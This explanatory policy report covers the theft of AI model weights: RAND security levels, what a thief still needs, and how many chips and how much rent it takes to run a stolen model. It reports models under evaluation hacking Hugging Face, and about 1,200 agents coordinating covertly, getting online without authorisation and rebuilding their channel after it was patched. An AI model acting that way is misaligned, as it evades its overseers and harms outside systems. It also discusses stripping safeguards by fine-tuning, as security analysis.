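# Computing power as the last barrier after theft of AI models that automate research or act autonomously

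## What is stolen when model weights are stolen, and how is protection graded?

Model weight security is the part of computer security that protects trained artificial intelligence (AI) models from theft. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model and alter it. AI companies have a commercial reason to guard the weights, and researchers and governments are also concerned that a sufficiently capable model could do serious damage if it were stolen.

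How much protection a model deserves depends on what it can do. Two abilities get special attention in that debate, doing AI research and acting autonomously over many steps without a person in charge of each. A thief who wants a stolen model to do either seems to need little more than computing power, or "compute" in the field's shorthand, whereas a thief who wants its help with a biological weapon still has to find a laboratory and a pathogen.

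### What the file contains

Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple, connected calculating units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific review that governments launched at a summit in 2023, explains that each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Before training, the weights are arbitrary. During training, the model makes a prediction from an example, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights settle into values that produce useful output. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so all of them depend on those values.

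Most of the effort goes into the first round of training, called pre-training. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, to make it follow instructions, improve it at some speciality, or teach it to refuse certain requests. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer runs a question or task through the weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights.

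Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune the model without paying for the research and training that produced it. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding all earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Bengio and colleagues note that fine-tuning V3 on reasoning examples from another DeepSeek model reportedly cost about $10,000.

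*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND and the source of most of the subject's vocabulary, singles out the weights mainly because they combine everything that is hard to assemble, namely computing, training data and improvements in method. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, RAND cites estimates of thousands of chip-years of computing and $78 million in training costs, along with a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data. The resulting file takes up a few terabytes at most, because its size depends on the number of weights and not on the work of finding good values for them. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, whether they are random or the result of months of training.

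RAND argues that a thief who has the weights file lacks only the compute for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. Inference costs very little per word compared with training. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and an expert might work it out from the structure of the weights.

The file does not include the training data, the training code, or most of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how for building better models. They say that stolen weights can be used at once, without further research, while a stolen insight is useful only to an organisation with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but can then improve successive generations of models. A thief can infer some of these methods from the weights. If the stolen model were itself a competent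 AI researcher, the thief could also set it to work on rediscovering the missing know-how.

The size of model weights also helps the defender. Someone can reveal a technique in conversation at a party, but terabytes of weights have to travel over a network or on a physical device, which RAND counts among the reasons why protecting them is feasible. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of deliberate theft up to December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

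### Which safeguards go with the file

Most developers of leading models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Every request therefore passes through the company's machines, where much of what people think of as AI safety happens. The company knows which account sent each request. It can screen inputs and outputs, look for patterns of abuse over weeks, close accounts, and correct a fault for all users at once. These safeguards come from the software and staff around the weights, so they are missing when a thief runs the model elsewhere.

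A model's refusals, such as declining to help with a weapon, do travel with the file because fine-tuning built them into the weights, but more fine-tuning can undo them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) described losing these refusals and losing control over who uses the model as much worse than losing the intellectual property. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes the possibility that an adversary removes the safeguards and distributes the unrestricted model at scale.

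Experience with open-weight models, which anyone may download, supports the pessimistic view of refusals. Researchers have repeatedly removed safeguards from such models by retraining them on harmful examples, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that there are fundamental limits to how well a developer can safeguard a model once others hold its weights. The most promising countermeasure is to take dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This resists malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, according to one result they cite. It may be a real option for knowledge of pathogens, but it is hard to see how it would help with AI research, where the dangerous skills are programming, running experiments and understanding machine learning, which are much of what customers pay for.

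Stolen weights, like openly released ones, can't be recalled. But a company that plans to release its weights can test the model with that in mind and withhold it if it seems too dangerous, while a company that plans to keep its weights private may rely on filters and monitoring that don't apply to a stolen copy. Closed models are also more capable on average. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year, and that lead is roughly what a thief gains over someone who downloads an open model.

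Some defences survive a theft because they were never part of the model or the company's service. Firms that make DNA to order can screen the requested sequences and check who their customers are. Owners of computer systems can patch known flaws, require a second proof of identity at login and keep backups offline. Governments can stockpile vaccines. Bengio and colleagues list such measures under societal resilience, but say there is little evidence on how well any of them would work against AI-assisted attacks. Their examples cover biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, synthetic media and manipulation. The cyber defences would apply to an autonomous model that tried to break into other people's systems, but the list includes no measure for a stolen model that does AI research in a private data centre.

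### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Much of the policy discussion is about preventing theft, because little can be put right afterwards. Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker, so RAND defined five classes of attacker by their "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given level should be able to stop attackers of the same-numbered class and below. The resources in the table are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

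| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with some security expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access |
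| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state backing |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

This report uses "top-tier weight security" to mean protection intended to hold against states, which covers SL4 and SL5. The gap between the two levels is large. The most capable states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so SL4 protects against something close to routine espionage. SL5 protects against OC5 operations, the handful that such a state cares about most. RAND accordingly defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely" thwart most OC4 operations, but an SL5 system only as one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations.

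RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it considers the probable minimum. At SL2, a company encrypts the weights and keeps them only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds restricted software interfaces that let authorised staff use the weights with less risk of anyone copying them. At SL4, the hardware itself limits how fast data can leave the system, so a file as large as the weights takes longer to steal. SL5 requires a completely isolated network for storage and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

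These lists are informed guesses, and they are less reliable at the higher security levels. RAND consulted about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about how to defend against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that has implemented every SL5 measure may therefore have more security than it needs, or less than SL5 is meant to provide.

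In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the top level, to be out of reach, and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart, who helps to lead a task force on SL5, informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few taking on parts of SL4. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology says that, on the present course, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI systems can automate AI research. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, so work towards SL5 is evidently under way, though a working data centre that meets the standard is still some way off.

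RAND did not say which models need which level. Its levels connect measures with the attackers those measures would probably stop, but do not in themselves "imply what security outcomes are required". When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights in July 2026, they also did not prescribe levels, and left each organisation to decide what deserves protection. Any claim that a particular ability calls for SL4 or SL5 therefore needs its own argument, whether it comes from a government, a critic or a developer's safety policy.

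### The two abilities at issue

AI research automation is a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human help. If a company wanted to train its next model at lower cost, a model with this ability would propose a change to the training method, write the code, start a set of small test runs, and use the results to decide what to try next, repeating this for weeks. Thiergart describes a "snowball point" at which models do so many of the critical parts of the research cycle that progress starts to become self-reinforcing. A thief with such a model would gain something like a research staff that could improve the model itself.

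Autonomous action is a broader category than automated research. An autonomous agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and set up to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had gone rogue and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Those models had not been stolen, so OpenAI could investigate and intervene. If a stolen copy did the same, only the thief could intervene, and the thief may have wanted the break-in to happen.

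Automating research and acting autonomously both happen entirely on computers, so society's checks on laboratories and dangerous materials hardly affect them. If the weights are stolen, what can still prevent harm?

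## What else would a thief need before a stolen model could do harm?

The barriers that remain after a model is stolen depend on what the thief lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the problem using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and staff. A state laboratory already has most of what it needs and a novice has very little, so the model's help may be enough for the laboratory but useless to the novice. The gate's height represents how difficult an outcome is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

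For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the other things a thief would need are mostly physical. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. Nuclear weapons are even harder to build, because no model can supply enriched uranium or the plant to make it.

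The table lists what a thief who has the weights would still need for each harmful use. Every use takes some compute to run the model, so the table lists compute only for uses that require little else.

| Harmful use | What the thief still needs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A pathogen or synthetic DNA, a laboratory, practical skill | DNA-synthesis firms, laboratories and their regulators |
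| Chemical weapons | Precursor chemicals, equipment, a means of dispersal | Chemical suppliers, customs and export authorities |
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material, specialised plant, precision manufacturing | States, with international inspectors watching |
| Cyberattacks | Compute, an internet connection, a target with exploitable flaws | Chip makers and cloud providers; the target's owners, who can repair the flaws |
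| AI research automation | Compute to run the model and its experiments; engineers, software, data and know-how | Chip makers and cloud providers; for the rest, largely the thief's own organisation |
| Autonomous agents | Compute, software tools, usually an internet connection and accounts | Chip makers and cloud providers; operators of networks and online services |

### The uses that stay digital

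A thief who wanted faster AI research would load the weights onto accelerators, connect the model to a programming environment and set aside other accelerators for its test runs. The thief could then use whatever worked to improve the stolen model or train a successor to take over the research. All of this can happen inside one data centre. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as "a primarily digital domain" with many clear measures of success. It concentrates on progress through software because an improved model can go back to work almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A thief would benefit from the same short cycle and would not need a chip factory.

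Autonomous agents usually also need a connection to the outside world. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got theirs without help. Chan and colleagues describe roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another but coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without authorisation. CSIS adds that OpenAI had earlier noticed agents communicating and patched the weaknesses they were using, but agents recreated the channel within days. OpenAI was already supplying these agents with compute, so they never had to look for it.

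Cyberattacks are also entirely digital, but their victims can respond. When a system's owner repairs a flaw, the repair works against every copy of the model, stolen or not. AI can also help find and repair flaws. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS.

Evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more is mixed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI agents and European cybersecurity law, cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When a successful defense required keeping the system running and preventing every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacker won 115 of the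 117 rounds in which the defender submitted changes to the source code. The attacker could read each patch and look for a way around it, and the rounds belonged to continuing sessions, so the 115 losses weren't independent. Still, they suggest that a patch that stops the original attack often leaves a related weakness open.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks defenders will succeed if they adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. The paper adds that the advantage goes to whoever can access, afford and operate the most capable systems. A theft could therefore hurt defenders even if AI favours them overall, because the thief might have a better model than most of the organisations under attack.

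No patch can stop AI research in a private data centre, because there is no victim with a system to repair. Targets can adapt to autonomous agents that attack computers or defraud people, but outsiders have nothing to adapt to when agents work only on their owner's machines.

Compute may therefore be enough for a thief to speed up AI research, but faster research is not yet a harm in the sense of the ladder and the gate, which require a specified outcome. Some of the most feared uses of the resulting models also need more than compute, and a thief who wants to make a biological weapon still needs a laboratory. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because physical experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also describe outcomes that need fewer physical steps, such as a state turning a modest military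 lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, or people losing control of the systems that automated research produces.

### Other candidates for a barrier

An input is a chokepoint if the thief needs it and somebody else can withhold it or watch who is using it. Some obstacles to AI research are not chokepoints. Chan and colleagues point out that discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a large training run can take three months or more. These obstacles would slow a thief down, but no government or company can strengthen them in response to a theft.

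A thief today would need engineering skill to spread a very large model across many accelerators, keep it running and notice when its research goes wrong. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People were still closely involved in about three quarters of the work, even though the company had strong reasons to automate it. GPT-6, one of the strongest models of 2026, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But such a large rise in Anthropic's figure in five months suggests that the need for skilled staff may not last, because a model that can replace AI engineers would supply much of the skill its thief lacked.

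The software around the model is easier to replace. Developers surround a model with instructions, tools and programs that divide up long tasks, and Google DeepMind has remarked that faster research comes from such whole systems and not from the model alone. A thief who took only the weights would lack this software, but could write new programs, adapt public ones or have the model do the programming. *Daydreaming* (2026), a paper on copying the hidden skills of commercial AI agents, shows that an outsider can build a working substitute for such a component by observing how it handles tasks. Recovering the exact original is generally impossible, but a thief would only need a copy that works. Missing software would therefore add expense and delay, but would be unlikely to stop a thief.

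A thief needs training data only to improve the model, and the stolen model can produce much of it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, and Chinese companies have been doing this at scale without access to the weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from American intelligence, cyber-defence and law-enforcement agencies, accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from leading American models. According to the advisory, the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them, and used a grey market of intermediaries to avoid geographic restrictions and make their requests harder to trace. A thief with the weights could generate the same material privately,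 limited only by the number of accelerators available.

AI research is also unusually well suited to learning without outside data, because an agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. In AI research, more compute can therefore largely make up for a shortage of data.

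A thief would also need electricity, a physical resource that somebody else usually controls. The amount needed rises with the number of chips. A few servers can run on an ordinary commercial supply, but tens of thousands of accelerators need tens of megawatts and a substantial grid connection, which are difficult to hide. A thief who rents computers gets the electricity with them. It therefore makes more sense to count electricity as part of the compute barrier than as a separate one.

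### The know-how missing from the file

Algorithmic insights are the strongest remaining candidate for what else a thief would need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by the stage at which developers use them. Training insights include model architectures, ways to select and clean data, techniques that keep a long training run stable, and "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Post-training insights include methods for training a model on people's preferences between answers. A third group makes finished models cheaper to run or better at complex tasks.

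A thief with the weights but none of these insights could probably still use publicly known techniques to run the model and fine-tune it for a particular purpose, though perhaps at a higher cost. The missing insights would matter most when the thief tried to build a successor, because the file contains no record of which data the developer threw away, how the developer divided its compute between a larger model and a longer run, or which promising ideas had failed.

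More compute can partly make up for this ignorance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone whose methods were a year out of date would need almost three times as much compute to match a current developer, and someone two years behind would need about eight times as much. These figures are rough because progress is uneven and some techniques work only at large scale. Still, poor know-how seems to raise the compute barrier, and so is not a wholly separate obstacle.

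Keeping the insights secret is also much harder than guarding the weights. Staff can confine weights to a few servers, while a training recipe may exist in code, internal documents and the memories of the people who developed it. An attacker can steal the code, read a screen over someone's shoulder or question a former employee. Many engineers need the knowledge to do their jobs, and outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from a product's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Of the 44 attack methods they list, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights and six are specific to insights. Their experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal things in casual conversation.

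The report uses an invented company to show how secrecy can hinder research. A researcher choosing training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. With no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the highest of the five security levels for insights, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two people in a separate, shielded building prepare a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff bring it to the researcher on removable media. The experts disagreed about whether this much security would be worth the damage to productivity and collaboration.

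An organisation might therefore protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at only the second level, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider reasonable in some circumstances. But an attacker who could defeat SL4 would then probably find the insights easier to steal than the weights. It would be unwise to assume that a state, at least, would steal only the weights.

Know-how also spreads without theft. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks trends in AI, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. This may be a sign that rival developers learn or rediscover methods quickly. But the American advisory suggests that some have also caught up by distilling the leading models, so the gap in know-how may not be as short as the gap between models.

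### What each kind of thief could supply

A state with a large technology industry could supply nearly everything, including engineers, electricity, data and intelligence services that could seek the missing insights. It could also pass the weights to domestic companies. NSA, CISA and FBI judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation campaigns, which suggests that it tolerated them but doesn't show that it directed them. Such a state is most likely to run short of compute, which is also the input that other countries have the best chance of restricting. A state with skilled spies but no AI industry would be in a weaker position, because it would also lack experienced engineers.

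An established AI company could provide the staff, software and data, and would already have many insights of its own. The six companies in the advisory all train models, so they could use stolen weights without first building a research organisation. It is less certain how much compute they could spare, because the stolen model would compete for it with their own training and paying customers.

A criminal syndicate in RAND's OC3 class could probably learn to run a stolen model with public software, or hire someone who could, and it already knows how to make money from hacking and fraud. For those crimes, it might need little more than some rented accelerators. It would have far more trouble using the model for AI research, which needs much more compute and is slow to yield returns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who can't exploit a stolen insight might sell it to someone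 who can. Stolen weights could be sold in the same way, so a thief with few resources may be dangerous mainly because it could supply a more capable group.

The claim that a thief would need only compute is thus close to accurate for a state or company with an AI industry behind it. Other thieves would also need skilled people, at least until models can do more of the engineering themselves.

### A single barrier with few suppliers

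Someone who wants a biological weapon has to get past several barriers, any of which can stop the project. Not all of these barriers are well maintained. CSIS notes that the American government's revised framework for screening synthetic DNA orders is about a year overdue. A state that wants to automate AI research with a stolen model may face only one substantial barrier, computing power, and little else would stop it if that barrier failed.

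But compute has advantages as a barrier. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four properties that set it apart from the other inputs to AI: outsiders can detect large amounts of it, suppliers can exclude people from using it, regulators can count it, and very few companies produce it. Any number of people can use the same technique at once, but a chip running one person's model is unavailable to others. The paper compares compute with uranium for these reasons.

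Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* adds that TSMC also essentially controls the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory in quantity. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the packaging and memory supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production, which phones and ordinary computers also use. A newcomer who found a factory to make the processors would still have to secure packaging and memory, and Epoch AI describes all three memory makers as effectively sold out.

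Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Governments that wanted to know who was using large amounts of compute could learn a good deal from these five American companies.

Several things weaken this control. Manufacturers can withhold only new chips, and buyers who expect restrictions can stock up in advance. In Epoch AI's component estimates, about 38% of memory supply in late 2024 is unaccounted for, an unusually large share that fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before American export controls took effect. The cloud companies also rent much of their compute to others, and Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A thief would therefore have many places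 to look for capacity outside the companies that take weight security most seriously.

How easily compute can be governed also depends on quantity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that many individuals can each download a released model and run it on their own hardware. Nobody would notice a few accelerators among millions. A thief might also reduce the amount of compute needed. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones and so get around chip controls. Smaller models usually lose some of the original's ability, perhaps most on the hardest research tasks.

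## How much computing does it take to run a stolen model?

A thief who wants to run a stolen model at a useful speed has to hold all of its weights in the fast memory attached to the accelerator chips. The memory needed is the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the bytes each one takes up, plus working memory for the conversations in progress. Dividing that total by the memory on each chip gives the minimum number of chips.

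Suppose the model has 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, for a total of 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill a little over 14 of them. The thief would use 16, because these chips usually come in servers of eight. At half a byte per parameter, the weights shrink to 1 terabyte and fit on eight H200s, with 128 gigabytes to spare.

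The spare memory matters because a model saves intermediate results for every token it has read. Without this "key-value cache", it would have to reprocess the whole conversation before producing each new token. Every conversation needs its own cache, and agents' conversations are long because they accumulate the results of tool use. The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replays recorded sessions of coding agents, whose requests average about 27,000 tokens and sometimes exceed 100,000.

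### Checking the sum against a real model

The leading American companies don't publish the size of their models, so the best available substitute is a large open-weight model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in about half a byte each. That month, Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of professional tasks.

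At half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1,400 gigabytes. Hyperstack, a cloud provider, measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, because some parts of the model use more than half a byte per parameter. The table divides the measured size by the memory of each of four Nvidia chips, from oldest to newest, to show how many would be needed to hold the model. For comparison, it also lists hardware on which the model is known to run.

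| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips needed for the weights alone | Chips in a working setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The last two rows are the official minimums in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular open-source program for running models. Eight B200s fall only about 25 gigabytes short, but Spheron (2026), another cloud provider, reports that the model won't load on them. The H100 example comes from Hyperstack, which had the model ready for use eleven minutes after the software started.

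The H200 row comes from a user's report on Hugging Face, which also shows how little spare memory a minimum setup can leave. Dividing the weights among 16 chips should put 98 gigabytes on each, but the user measured 103. The remaining working memory could hold about 309,000 tokens, enough for eleven agents with average-length requests but less than a third of the longest conversation Kimi K3 can handle.

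The simple calculation can underestimate how many chips a model needs. Moonshot's older Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters at one byte each, so its weights should just fit on eight H200s. But the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 as the smallest cluster for conversations of up to 128,000 tokens. The eight H200s in the half-byte example above would have just as little memory to spare. Northflank (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3 as a full commercial service.

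Software can raise the hardware requirement too. The Hugging Face user first tried an early version of vLLM, but a bug made it load 130 gigabytes onto each chip, which left too little memory for conversations. A different program worked after two further fixes. Moonshot had shared Kimi K3's design with vLLM's developers before the release so that they could prepare. Someone who stole a closed model would get no such help and would probably waste some hardware capacity until they had tuned the software.

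### From one copy to thousands of agents

One copy of a model can serve many agents at once. To produce a token, an accelerator has to fetch weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. It can then apply those weights to several conversations with little extra work. This is called batching, and it raises total output but slows each conversation. On the Hugging Face user's 16 H200s, a single request ran at 16.8 tokens per second. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to 147, or fewer than three per request.

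Batching is especially valuable for models like Kimi K3, which divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only some of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to the cloud provider Lambda. Using only a few experts saves much calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different ones. A thief running one agent would have to keep all the experts in memory, with most of them idle.

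Published throughput figures can overstate how many agents a chip can run. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports that one B300 handles 7,855 tokens per second when each user receives 30 per second, and 2,027 when each receives 200. These totals include input as well as output, so if we divide 7,855 by 30, the result, more than 260 agents per chip, is too high. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found that agents' requests consist overwhelmingly of material already in the cache.

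Artificial Analysis' benchmark counts agents directly, adding them until responses become too slow. Its first results used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At 30 tokens per second for each agent, Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300, a version of the B300 that comes in racks of 72, but only 1.4 per chip on the H200. Part of the gap may be due to tuning, since Nvidia optimised the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 itself and warned that the H200 setup might have more room for improvement. Memory also contributes to the gap. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that the H200 runs out of fast memory for conversations as users are added, and that moving the conversations to slower memory causes long delays.

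Kimi K3 is larger, and its published settings support fewer agents per chip, about three. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of configurations for particular machines, includes one for up to 56 simultaneous sessions on 16 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and another for 48 on 16 AMD chips. These are settings engineers have tried, so the true limit could be higher.

The next table scales up the three rates. The rent is based on $9.50 per chip-hour, the price of a B300 in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* in late 2026. Nebius charges $5.40 an hour for an H200.

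| Accelerators | Agents at 1.4 per chip (H200, DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Agents at 3 per chip (Kimi K3 settings) | Agents at 57.5 per chip (GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Rent for a year at $9.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 300 | 5,750 | $8.3 million |
| 10,000 | 14,000 | 30,000 | 575,000 | $832 million |
| 100,000 | 140,000 | 300,000 | 5.75 million | $8.3 billion |

The number of agents that a given number of chips can run varies by a factor of forty, depending on the type of chip, the size of the model and the quality of the software. Without these details, the number of chips a thief has is a poor guide to how many agents they could run. The largest figures also depend on there being enough useful work for millions of agents, and on the thief's tasks being similar to coding sessions.

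Rents are less uncertain than that, but they change quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, while the H200 had risen 14.7% in a week to $6.88. Two weeks earlier, Spheron was offering B300s for about $6.74 each on "spot" terms, which are cheaper because the provider can take the machines back. SemiAnalysis uses $2.26 to $3.00 an hour in its cost model. A very large customer with a long contract might get closer to that range. At those rates, 100,000 chips would cost between $2 billion and $2.6 billion a year.

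### Is the cost of running a model negligible?

Sella Nevo directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 report on model weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that inference usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, which he called "negligible" compared with the cost of producing the weights. At half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would buy more than 15 trillion tokens.

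His argument still holds for a first copy. Eight B300s at Nebius' price cost $76 an hour, or about $666,000 a year, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions. But a large provider can offer half a cent per 1,000 tokens when it keeps its chips busy with many customers. vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight GB300s. At $76 an hour, a thief with one agent would pay about 19 cents per 1,000 tokens. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, would reduce this to about 6 cents, but the thief would first have to train a small model to match the stolen one.

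Nevo was most worried about someone using a stolen model to do "something terrible", and a few thousand pages of advice might be enough for that. AI research and autonomous operations take far more computing. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers improve results further by letting them reason for longer or running several in parallel. In Artificial Analysis' July test, Kimi K3 cost an average of $10.57 per task, about ten times as much as its predecessor, partly because it produced more text. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 can divide one job among as many as 300 agents, according to GMI Cloud. At three agents per chip, a job that size would occupy 100 chips.

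Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in the compute used to run models would make it less important to secure the weights of closed models. If a model reaches its best performance only on hundreds of chips, its weights are worth much less to someone who has eight. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord had softened this to "somewhat" less important and made it depend on where the extra compute goes. His argument applies if the compute goes to customers' tasks, but if developers use it for more elaborate training, the gains are stored in the weights, which makes them more valuable to steal.

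Using more tokens can also narrow the gap between a model that anyone can download and a stolen one. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A would-be thief with plenty of chips might therefore get some of what it wanted from an open-weight model.

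This substitution has limits, and better models often make better use of extra compute. Goemans and colleagues note that longer thinking did little for earlier models, and that complex teams of agents can bring increasing returns when the model is highly capable. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for thieves with few chips. A state with 100,000 accelerators could run the stolen model at full strength, and might gain more from a better model than a small group would, because all of its agents would improve at once.

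### Shrinking the model

A thief who is short of chips can try to shrink the model, for example by quantising it, which means rounding each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. Going from two bytes per parameter to one halves the memory for the weights, and going to half a byte halves it again. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists eight H200s for a trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter, compared with the 16 that Kimi K2 needs at one byte.

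vLLM describes the smaller format as lossless, but Moonshot had trained the model to work with rounded weights. Kimi K3 had the same preparation. Rounding a model that its developer didn't prepare usually costs some accuracy, and the damage tends to grow as the bits run out. A small loss may be tolerable in a conversation but more serious for an agent that has to take hundreds of correct steps in a row. If the developer has already moved to half a byte, as Moonshot has, most of the easy savings are gone before the theft.

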